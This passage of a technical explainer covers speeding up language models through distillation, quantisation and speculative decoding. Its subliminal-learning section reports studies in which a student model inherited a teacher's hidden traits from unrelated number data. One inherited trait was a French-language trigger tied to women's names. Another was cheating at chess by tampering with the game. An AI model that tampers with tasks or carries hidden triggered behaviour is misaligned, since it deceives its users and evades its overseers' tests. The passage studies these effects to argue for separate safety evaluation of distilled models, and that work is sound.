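| 1.9 | 2.207 | 0.307 |
| 1.8 | 2.214 | 0.414 |
| 1.7 | 2.225 | 0.525 |

The weakest teacher in the table makes the student slightly worse than no teacher. The best teacher has a loss of about 1.95, and the student slowly gets worse as the teacher improves beyond that. (The constants are rounded, so the third decimal is approximate.) The rise in the student's loss at the bottom of the table is about as large as the formula's error, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw it directly in their training runs. For a developer, the main lesson is that the extra strength of a much stronger teacher is wasted on a small student, though it does little harm.

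The paper explains the effect with a simplified mathematical model in which the teacher can combine more basic patterns than the student can. The teacher's total weight is limited, so using patterns the student cannot reproduce leaves less weight for the ones they share. The student then receives a weaker version of the patterns it could have learned. Small neural networks trained on an artificial puzzle showed the same U-shaped curve.

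One proposed remedy is to distil in stages through a model of intermediate size. Yim, Ko and Bharadawaj (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Distillation*, tested this on OPT, a family of models from 2022. They scored the models' answers by overlap with human-written reference answers. A 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 26.7 when it learned directly from a 13-billion-parameter teacher, and 30.6 with a 6.7-billion-parameter model in between. With the older GPT-2 models, one intermediate step helped, but the smallest student did worse with two than with direct distillation.

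These results are hard to interpret because the final students often scored higher than the original teacher, which suggests that word overlap is a poor measure of what they had learned from it. The scaling law offers a simpler remedy, choosing a teacher with a suitable loss in the first place.

### When a teacher is worth its cost

Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running it on existing text takes about two. Suppose that a developer wants the 1-billion-parameter student above and trains a 10-billion-parameter teacher for it:

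| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Train the student on 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Score those tokens with the teacher | 2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Train the teacher on 200 billion tokens | 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10²² |

The whole project takes about 24 times as much computation as training the student alone. The formula for ordinary training gives this teacher a loss of 1.97, which is almost ideal for the student and brings the student's loss to about 2.20. Without a teacher, the student could reach 2.20 by training on roughly 190 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, which would take about 5 × 10²⁰ more operations. So the developer uses 1.4 × 10²² operations on the teacher to save 5 × 10²⁰, and the scoring alone takes about four times as many operations as the teacher saves.

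Distillation can save compute overall if several students train on the same text, because the teacher then has to score it only once. About four students of this size would together save as much compute as the scoring uses, and about 28 would save enough to offset the teacher's training as well. Larger students each save more, so by the same calculation two students with 3 billion parameters would offset the scoring, and about a dozen would offset both the scoring and the training.

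But sharing the teacher's scores requires storing them. A common shortcut is to keep only the scores for the most likely tokens. When Busbridge and colleagues did this, the students performed worse unless they also learned from the actual next token in the text.

The teacher is normally a product that its developer sells anyway, so its training can be left out of the calculation. Training the student and the scoring together take 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. Each token that the student processes in place of the teacher saves about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations, so the savings match that total after about 140 billion tokens. A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day would reach that point in two weeks, provided that the student is good enough for those requests.

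Busbridge and colleagues also searched for the best combination of teacher, student and data under different ways of counting compute. When they included the teacher's training and distilled a single student, distillation never beat ordinary training with the same total compute. When they counted only the student's training, distillation did better up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students, and then ordinary training caught up. For the 1-billion-parameter student, the formulas give about the same loss for both methods at a trillion tokens, around 2.14.

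With enough text, ordinary training catches up with distillation, because a teacher helps the student learn from less text but does not change what a network of a given size can represent.

The best teacher also depends on which compute is counted. If only the teacher's scoring counts, the best teacher is a small model trained on far more text than usual, because it takes little compute to run. If the teacher's training counts and the developer can reuse its scores, the best teacher is whichever model reaches the desired loss with the least training compute.

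These results are consistent with the large gains DeepSeek got from R1's samples. The scaling law compares a teacher's probabilities with ordinary text of the same kind, whereas R1's samples contained long chains of reasoning that ordinary web text mostly lacks. The study's models were also too weak to test reasoning, and most scored close to chance on standard mathematics and knowledge tests. The law predicts average loss, and a student with a low average loss can still do badly on particular kinds of task.

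### Facts the student did not know

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but targeted tests showed that the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and gained little in factual accuracy. Those models and methods are now out of date, and recent experiments have separated facts from skills more carefully.

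Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, invented facts that no model could have seen or worked out. Each was a table of random digits in which the model was given two digits and had to recall a third. The student learned 20 tables and never saw another five. It also learned to do calculations in a chain, where each step uses the previous result, but not in a branching tree, where it has to remember one result while working out another.

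One copy of the student then learned the five missing tables, and another learned to handle trees. Each copy taught the original student through on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Averaged over four small models, students of the tree teacher solved 79% of trees with shapes they had not been trained on, compared with under 1% for a control group. Students of the table teacher answered only 13% of questions about the missing tables.

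The choice of divergence explains most of the difference. If a student gives the correct digit almost no probability, reverse KL gives it almost no weight either, so training does little to raise that probability. Forward KL weights the digit by the teacher's probability, which is close to 1. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, accuracy on the missing tables rose from 11% to 54% in a Qwen model and from 33% to 94% in a Gemma model. Whether the student or the teacher had generated the training text made little difference.

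The pattern was similar with real questions. A teacher had learned the answers to 809 questions about events of 2026 and got 85% of them right. Its student scored 11% before on-policy distillation and 10% afterwards. On competition mathematics, distillation from a different teacher raised the student's score from 17% to 24%, about a quarter of the way to the teacher's 44%.

This second test used a single small model, and the gain in mathematics was 13 problems out of 201. The result for facts is more convincing, because the student learned nothing even though it practised on the test questions themselves. Some of the trouble is specific to the method, since a training objective that mixes forward and reverse KL did better than either alone on both facts and trees.

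*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students had answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterwards. On factual questions, the students often wrote fluent but false answers, and extra computation while answering could not supply the missing knowledge. On reasoning tasks, some reached the right answer, then began rechecking it and changed it to a wrong one.

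A student can also learn a small set of examples too well. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, trained students of three sizes on about 200,000 tokens of a teacher's answers. After about twelve passes through this text, the students' loss on question answering had risen by 0.29 for the smallest and 4.85 for the largest. With nine times as much distinct text and the same total amount of training, the loss fell by about 1, but only on new questions from the same benchmark. On two other collections of questions, the students were still worse than before distillation.

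### Unfamiliar problems and long tasks

How much a student forgets can depend on settings that its main score does not reflect. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical reasoning, science and an arithmetic puzzle. They then tested the students on seven benchmarks from outside the training domain.

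With forward KL, the students averaged 71–73% on the tasks they had trained for at both the low and the high learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. On the seven other benchmarks, the average score changed by at most 1.3 points at the low rate but fell by 11 to 14 points at the high one. A developer who tested only the target tasks would have missed this drop.

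On-policy distillation did not prevent this forgetting, and its best average on the target tasks was 72%, compared with 73% for training on text the teacher wrote. This weakens the general case for the method. Students that had trained on their own text did better on harder versions of the arithmetic puzzle, but that advantage did not reliably last when the researchers added reinforcement learning afterwards.

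Other studies report that small students are fragile in similar ways:

- *MIND* (2026) reports that ordinary distillation often makes a 1.5-billion-parameter model worse on tasks only slightly different from its training data.
- According to *Probing to Refine* (2026), distilled models often fail when a problem they can solve is turned around. They may know that 5 − 2 = 3 but miss 3 + 2 = 5.
- *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how much models write about a problem with how long people take to solve it. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the base models of its students and only 0.34 for the students themselves.

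The last result suggests that the students copied R1's tendency to write at length without learning which problems require it. A student that writes too much about easy problems loses some of the speed it gains by being smaller. The statistical evidence is modest, however, and reinforcement learning after distillation might correct the tendency.

Long tasks magnify small differences between student and teacher. If a teacher gets each step right 99% of the time and a student 98%, they look almost equal on single steps. But on a 100-step task where any error is fatal, the teacher succeeds 37% of the time and the student 13%. Similarly, Tang and Yang's student models answered 13% of single questions about the missing tables correctly, but only 0.5% of problems that required several such answers in a row.

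How the student was trained also matters. *Position* (2026) argues that a student trained only on final answers, without the reasoning behind them, tends to find shortcuts that work on typical problems and fail on longer ones. The paper doesn't measure this, but the claim fits the results for the invented tables, where students that practised whole calculations could handle trees of a new shape.

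### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from text that has nothing to do with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

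1. The researchers instruct a model to love a certain animal, such as owls. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random numbers.
3. A program removes every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about the animal. The researchers then ask it for its favourite animal.

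For most of the animals, the student named the teacher's animal more often than a control student did. The effect was stronger for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, one Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. In a test with one of the animals, a simple statistical classifier could barely tell the teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones.

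Teacher and student normally have to share a base model for a trait to pass between them through unrelated data such as numbers. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A shared base model probably matters because two copies of one model store information in the same way, so a change to the weights that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also makes its other behaviour more like the teacher's. In an unrelated model, the same change would not have that side effect.

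Even with a shared base model, the effect is unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral 8B. They also found that students chose a few animals less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured those animals. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when this set had an intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

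The effect also depended on the hidden instructions at the start of the conversation. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when those instructions were the same as in training, and in 13% without them, not far above the original model's 9%.

Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that a teacher can pass on more than simple preferences to its student. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. Students trained on these answers improved at counting letters from 27% to as much as 60%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58% of games,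 compared with 11% for the original model.

All of these students used LoRA, so the results do not resolve Nief and colleagues' objection. It is still unknown how far subliminal learning affects models when all their weights are trained. In practice, though, teachers and students often share a base model, as they did for DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash but not for R1 and its students.

### Why a distilled variant needs its own safety evaluation

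The experiments above give developers several reasons to check whether a distilled model is about as safe as its teacher, even if they have already tested the teacher for safety.

A student may lose safe behaviour that its training did not cover. The students that dropped 11 to 14 points on other benchmarks still did well on their target tasks, and a student could similarly start to refuse fewer dangerous requests without anyone noticing. Training can change refusals by accident. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen model originally declined about 20–25% of questions about its favourite politician. It declined fewer of them after training on the politicians' number sequences, although the training text contained only numbers.

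A student may also inherit a fault that filtering the data cannot remove. The French-speaking student behaved normally unless a prompt contained a woman's name, so a test without such names would have missed the fault. A developer who knows that a teacher misbehaves under certain conditions should test the student under the same conditions, even if the training data look harmless.

A student may be more confident than its teacher when it is wrong. Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that tokens they gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Students trained only on the teacher's most likely token were overconfident, and more training made this worse. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) therefore recommends testing small models for calibration, safety margins and consistency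 over long conversations, in addition to the benchmarks developers usually report.

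## How much speed does lower numerical precision give?

Unlike distillation, quantisation keeps all of a model's weights and saves time by storing each one in fewer bits.

### Number formats and scales

Most developers train in a 16-bit format called BF16. A 16-bit number has about 65,000 possible values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. In integer formats such as INT8 and INT4, the values are evenly spaced. In floating-point formats such as FP8 and FP4, the values are closer together near zero, where most weights are. The FP4 values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

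Weights rarely match these values, so each group of weights shares a scale. The software divides every weight in the group by the scale and stores the nearest available value. To use the weight, the chip multiplies the stored value by the scale again. Suppose that the largest weight in a group is −1.40 and the software uses the INT4 values from −7 to 7. A scale of 1.40 ÷ 7 = 0.2 makes that weight fit exactly:

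| Weight | Divided by 0.2 | Stored value | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 4.1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| −0.31 | −1.55 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 0.07 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.40 | −7 | −7 | −1.4 |

The scales take up memory too. In MXFP4, a standard 4-bit format, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale, for an average of 4.25 bits per number. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share one, for an average of 4.5.

MXFP4 scales must also be powers of two, which makes them easy to multiply by but imprecise. If the largest number in a block is 0.95, the standard rule gives a scale of 0.125. The largest FP4 value is 6, so MXFP4 stores 0.95 as 6 × 0.125 = 0.75. NVFP4 can use a scale close to 0.158, so it stores 0.95 almost exactly.

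### Outliers, GPTQ and AWQ

The largest number in a group sets the scale, so one outlier can cause large rounding errors in the rest. If the group above also contained a weight of 14, the scale would be 2, and the four weights would become 0, 0, 0 and −2. Outliers are worst among the activations, the intermediate numbers that the chip computes for each token. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* that some are up to 100 times the average. Small groups limit the damage because each outlier affects fewer numbers.

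Two widely used methods reduce the error further by taking into account how the weights affect the model's calculations. One, *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022), runs sample text through the model and rounds one column of weights at a time, adjusting the remaining weights after each column to compensate for the error so far. For example, if the weights 0.82 and −0.31 always receive equal inputs, together they multiply the input by 0.51. Rounding each to the nearest multiple of 0.2 gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.8, adds the missing 0.02 to the second to get −0.29, and rounds that to −0.2. The total is 0.6, which is slightly closer to 0.51.

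Such corrections add up over billions of weights. Frantar and colleagues used GPTQ to quantise OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, in about four hours on one GPU. The model's perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 8.34 before quantisation. At 4 bits it rose to 8.37 with GPTQ and 10.54 with simple rounding. At 3 bits it was 8.68 with GPTQ and about 7,300 with simple rounding, which means the model no longer worked.

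AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) relies on the finding that about 1% of weights matter far more than the others. These weights multiply large activations but need not be large themselves. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model quantised to 3 bits, keeping this 1% at full precision reduced perplexity from 23.5 to 11.4, compared with 10.9 for the original model. Keeping the largest 1% of weights at full precision instead reduced it only to 22.4.

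Mixed precision is hard to run efficiently on chips, so AWQ multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. If −0.31 in the table were important, AWQ might double it to −0.62, which rounds to −0.6. Halving the input then makes the weight act like −0.30, instead of the −0.4 it would round to without scaling. A factor that is too large raises the scale for the whole group and makes the other weights less accurate, so AWQ searches for a compromise.

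### Training for low precision

GPTQ and AWQ both work on a finished model. Quantisation-aware training instead rounds the weights, and often the activations, every time the model runs during training, so the training updates favour weights that work well after rounding. But a modern model has usually gone through several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are hard to repeat.

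A third approach uses the original model as the teacher of its own quantised copy. The copy learns to match the original's probabilities for each token by minimising forward KL. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, compared all three approaches on Nvidia's models. These are the scores on AIME 2025:

| Model (parameters) | 16 bits | Quantised after training | Quantisation-aware training | Original as teacher |
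|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super V1 (49 billion) | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron Nano V2 (9 billion) | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron 1.1 (7 billion) | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model got its skills mainly from reinforcement learning, and quantisation-aware training on older fine-tuning data undid some of that. Training the quantised copy to match a teacher's probabilities avoids this problem because the copy has nothing new to learn. It also reduces the need for suitable data. The 7-billion-parameter model still scored 62.0 in mathematics after training on programming text alone. The runs used between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens, far fewer than training a model from scratch requires.

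A model's developer can avoid repeating any training stages by including quantisation in the original training. OpenAI did this for its open models, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Both are mixture-of-experts models, which store many blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token. OpenAI quantised the expert weights, more than 90% of the total, to MXFP4 during the later stages of training. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and takes up 61 GiB, so it fits on a single 80 GB GPU, whereas at 16 bits it would need three.

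The Chinese company Moonshot AI used quantisation-aware training for the experts of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. The company's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* gives all benchmark scores at INT4, the precision of the model that people run. It gives no 16-bit scores for comparison, so we can't tell how much accuracy the model lost through quantisation.

### From smaller weights to faster output

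At 4 bits, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 35 GB instead of 140. Two H100s can read them in 5.3 milliseconds instead of 21, which raises the limit for a single stream from 47 tokens a second to about 189. With NVFP4's scales included, the weights take up 39 GB and the speedup is about 3.6 times instead of four.

The gain is smaller for a provider that already uses many chips to reach high speed, because quantisation does not shorten the delays between chips. Erdil's cube-root rule predicts 26% more speed for each halving of the bits, or 59% for two halvings. The simplified formula behind the rule gives a slightly larger gain of 75% for two halvings, from a maximum of 234 tokens a second at 16 bits on 26 chips to 409 at 4 bits on 10 chips.

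Large batches also reduce the gain. If only the weights are in 4 bits, the chip converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the arithmetic takes as long as before. On the two H100s, the arithmetic for 150 requests takes about 10.5 milliseconds, so 4-bit weights make each step only twice as fast. At 300 requests they give no speedup. Faster arithmetic requires the activations to be in low precision too, and a chip that can multiply low-precision numbers directly.

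Measured speedups over 16-bit precision vary widely. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) collects results for medium-sized open models serving one request at a time. The other rows come from papers that introduced new methods or software.

| Source | Test | Bits per weight | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantar and colleagues | OPT-175B on A100 GPUs | 3 | 3.25 |
| Frantar and colleagues | OPT-175B on A6000 GPUs | 3 | 4.5 |
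| Lin and colleagues | Various models on desktop, laptop and mobile GPUs | 4 | 3.2–3.3 |
| Egiazarian and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B on a B200 | 4 | up to 2.2 |
| Egiazarian and colleagues | RTX 5090, a consumer GPU | 4 | nearly 4 |
| *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* | Medium-sized models on three types of GPU | 4 | 1.35–2.12 |

The higher figures partly reflect slow baselines. Lin and colleagues compared their own optimised software with a standard implementation, so some of their gain came from better software rather than lower precision. On the B200, single layers ran up to 3.6 times as fast, but the whole model only 2.2 times, probably because attention and other steps stayed at higher precision. For a provider with good software and data-centre chips, a factor of about two seems more realistic than four.

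Moonshot AI also reports a roughly twofold speedup for Kimi K2 Thinking. The baseline was probably 8 bits, since *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* lists the model's file size as 594 GB and an earlier K2 model's as 1 terabyte, or about one byte per parameter.

### Accuracy at 8 and 4 bits

Eight bits cost almost nothing. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) found FP8 essentially lossless across its benchmarks, and later work agrees. At 4 bits, the loss depends on the format and the method. Egiazarian and colleagues quantised both the weights and the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and averaged its scores on four benchmarks:

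| Format | Simple rounding | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 78.9 | – |
| INT8 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| FP8 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| NVFP4 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| INT4 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| MXFP4 | 69.3 | 73.7 |

Larger models lost less accuracy, and with good methods they kept 98–99% of their original scores. Leaving the activations at 16 bits also reduces the loss. With only the weights in INT4, the models in *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* lost 0.4 to 1.4 points on a test of general knowledge, but up to about 4 points on school mathematics.

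NVFP4's lead over MXFP4 is less certain than it looks in the table. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) tried many combinations of methods on six small models. MXFP4 scored best on two of them and NVFP4 on four, and the choice of method mattered as much as the format. One method, which spreads an outlier across its block by mixing the block's numbers together, usually helped MXFP4 and hurt NVFP4. With 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations, the Llama model matched its 16-bit scores on all three tests. The team works at AMD, whose chips support MXFP4, while Nvidia developed NVFP4, so each company has an interest in the result.

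### Long reasoning

Reasoning models might be more fragile, because a small error can affect thousands of later tokens. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 on mathematics, science and programming. The table shows the change in the average score, in points, with the best method for each case:

| What was quantised | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
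|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, activations and KV cache, 8 bits | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Weights only, 4 bits | −1.4 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| Weights only, 3 bits | −10.7 | −4.5 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| Weights, activations and KV cache, 4 bits | −10.3 | −10.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |

The small gains in the first row are probably noise. The losses were larger on harder problems. With everything at 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points on AIME problems and none on primary-school mathematics, so losses on hard problems can fail to show up on an easy benchmark.

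Quantisation can also make a model write more, which offsets part of the speed gain. Liu and colleagues found that mild quantisation didn't change answer length, but answers grew longer at 3 bits or with everything at 4 bits, especially from small models. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) traces this to models that reach a correct intermediate answer and then keep reconsidering it. Making the models less likely to use 50 words typical of hesitation shortened the reasoning by 12–23%. A model that runs 1.6 times as fast but writes 20% more finishes its task only 1.33 times as fast.

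### Does more training data make quantisation harder?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models and quantised them afterwards. They found that the increase in loss followed this formula:

increase in loss = C × (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P ÷ c)

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and P is the number of bits per weight after quantisation. The fitted exponents a and b are similar, so the damage from quantisation depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter, and it grows exponentially as P decreases. Beyond some number of tokens, further training makes the quantised model worse even though the original keeps improving, possibly because longer training packs more information into each weight and rounding then destroys more of it.

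This would be a particular problem for fast models, because developers train small models on very large amounts of text. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the amount that uses training compute most efficiently.

Later work has weakened the conclusion. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantised hundreds of intermediate versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the damage from quantisation stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end of training. The researchers also trained a 160-million-parameter model on different amounts of text, from 10 to 100 billion tokens. Once the learning rate had fallen, the damage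 was about the same in every run.

Kumar and colleagues used a schedule that ties the learning rate to the length of training, so their experiments could not separate the effects of the two. The newer study covers much larger models and is more convincing on this point. It doesn't rule out an effect of data, since the damage still grew slowly with more text in a 70-million-parameter model. But developers can reduce the damage by choosing a different learning-rate schedule or averaging several versions of the weights.

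### The floor on bits

Lowering precision gives a limited speedup because each reduction in bits can be made only once. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a model at most four times as fast, and going from 4 bits to 1, the minimum, could give at most another factor of four. By the cube-root rule, even a perfect 1-bit model would be only 2.5 times as fast as the 16-bit original when each runs on its ideal number of chips.

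Loss of accuracy sets a limit well before that. With 2-bit weights in groups of 128, OPT-175B's perplexity rose from 8.34 to 9.58. Groups of 32 reduced it to 8.94, but the extra scales raised the average to about 2.6 bits, and the result was still slightly worse than plain 3-bit GPTQ. Training for low precision shifts the limit but doesn't remove it. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) models the loss of precision as a loss of parameters, so at some point a smaller model with more bits per weight is just as good. For large models, that point seems to be below 3 bits. Liu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model at 3 bits scored about 17 points higher on programming than a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which takes up about the same memory.

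Very low precision does not always save time, because the chip has to unpack the numbers before using them. On a small device, *Sustainable LLM Inference for Edge AI* (2025) measured 1.9–4.8 tokens a second at 4 bits and 1.4–1.7 at 16, but going down to 3 bits did not reliably increase speed.

The speedup also depends on which formats a chip supports. A100s do not support FP8 arithmetic, so on them FP8 only reduces memory traffic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply MXFP4 and NVFP4 numbers directly. According to Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell*, Moonshot AI chose INT4 for Kimi K2 Thinking to suit the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, because export restrictions keep Blackwell chips out of China. Baseten, an American company that serves models, had to convert the weights to NVFP4 before it could run the model at more than 100 tokens a second on eight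 Blackwell B200s.

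## How much faster can a model be served with its weights unchanged?

A provider that leaves the weights alone can still raise serial speed through smaller batches, more or faster chips, and speculative decoding.

### Smaller batches and more chips

The simplest step is to put fewer requests in each batch. In the earlier example of Llama 2 13B on eight Google chips, cutting the batch from 64 requests to 16 makes each stream 3.4 times as fast and raises the cost per token by only 17%. Cutting it from 8 requests to 1 makes each stream about 2.4 times as fast but more than triples the cost per token. Extra speed therefore costs a provider much less if its batches are large to begin with.

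A provider can also serve the model faster by spreading it over more chips, until the delays between the chips cancel the gain. In the simplified version of Erdil's model, the fastest arrangement costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest.

Speed is more expensive in the full model, which includes the time chips need to send data to each other. The amount of data grows with the batch. Erdil calculates that on an eight-chip machine, a batch of 100 requests per chip can add 16 microseconds to each exchange, or about 5 milliseconds per token for a model with 80 layers and four exchanges per layer. A provider that wants high speed therefore has to use batches well below the size that makes the best use of the chips, which raises the cost per token because each read of the weights serves fewer users.

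Customers seem willing to pay for faster serving. Providers' speeds and prices in 2024 fitted Erdil's model best if the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of the speed of generation. Doubling the speed would then justify paying up to about eight times as much per token.

### Speculative decoding

More chips shorten each pass through the model, while speculative decoding reduces the number of passes. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias at Google described the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind developed it independently and described it in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023).

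Checking a draft is fast because the chip reads the weights and the KV cache once for all the tokens, as in prefill. Chen and colleagues observe that checking a short draft takes about as long as generating a single token.

A round with k guesses has five steps:

1. The draft model writes k tokens, one at a time. The software records the probability q that the draft model gave to each.
2. The large model processes the whole draft in one pass. This yields its own probability p for each drafted token, as well as its probabilities for the token that would follow the draft.
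3. The software goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token with probability min(1, p ÷ q). It always accepts a token that the large model rates at least as likely as the draft model does.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement. It chooses among the tokens for which p is greater than q, in proportion to the difference p − q.
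5. If the software accepts the whole draft, it picks one more token using the large model's probabilities from step 2.

Each round therefore produces between one and k + 1 tokens, and the text follows exactly the probabilities that the large model would have produced alone. Suppose that only three tokens are possible after "The cat sat on the":

| Token | Large model (p) | Draft model (q) | Drafted and accepted | Added as a replacement | Total |
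|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| sofa | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| floor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft model proposes "mat" 80% of the time, which is too often. The software accepts three quarters of those proposals (0.6 ÷ 0.8), which gives the correct 60%. It replaces the rejected proposals, 20% of all cases, with "sofa", the only token that the draft model proposes too rarely.

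The same argument works for any probabilities. A token enters the text as an accepted guess with probability q × min(1, p ÷ q), which equals the smaller of p and q. If p is larger, the replacements supply the missing p − q. The total is always p, so a bad draft model makes generation slower without lowering its quality.

The guarantee covers only the probabilities, so the exact wording can still differ between two runs because of random choices. When Chen and colleagues tested speculative decoding on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the model solved 47.0% of a set of programming problems with it and 45.1% without it. They attributed the difference to chance.

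### Tokens per pass and the real speedup

Let a be the chance that the software accepts a drafted token, and assume that it is the same for every token. The average number of tokens per pass is then

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

The 1 is the token that every round produces even if the first guess fails. The second term is the chance that the first guess succeeds, the third is the chance that the first two both succeed, and so on. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4 tokens per pass. If drafting took no time, this would raise the two H100s' maximum from 47 tokens a second to about 158.

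Each guess added to the draft helps less than the one before, because it counts only if all the earlier guesses were right. Eight guesses would give an average of 4.3 tokens per pass, and no draft could raise that average above 5.

The time spent drafting reduces the speedup. If one step of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass, the speedup with k guesses is the number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + kc. Chinchilla took 14.1 milliseconds per token and its draft model took 1.8, so c was about 0.13, and four guesses added about half the time of a pass. That would reduce the speedup from 3.4 to about 2.2. Chen and colleagues measured speedups of 1.9 to 2.5 with four guesses. The highest was for programming, probably because code contains many predictable sequences.

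A more accurate draft model can be a worse choice if it is slow. Leviathan and colleagues translated text with an 11-billion-parameter model, always picking the most likely token. A draft model with 77 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 75% and made translation 3.4 times as fast. One with 800 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 82% but made translation only 1.7 times as fast.

The draft model's shape also affects its speed. Google served Chinchilla on 16 chips, but a 7-billion-parameter model runs fastest on four and slows down on 16 because of the extra communication between chips. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a wide 4-billion-parameter draft model with only eight layers, which needs less communication between chips.

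Rejected guesses also waste arithmetic. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, the large model processes five positions for every 3.4 tokens it produces, about 50% more work per token. This doesn't slow generation while the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, but large batches use the same spare capacity. With five positions per request, the two H100s reach their arithmetic limit at about 60 requests instead of 300. Speculative decoding can still help large batches when contexts are long, because reading the KV cache is then the bottleneck and speculative decoding reads it less often.

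Erdil's full model takes these costs into account. With Llama 3 8B as the draft model and an acceptance rate of 80%, it gives these results on H100s:

| Model | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
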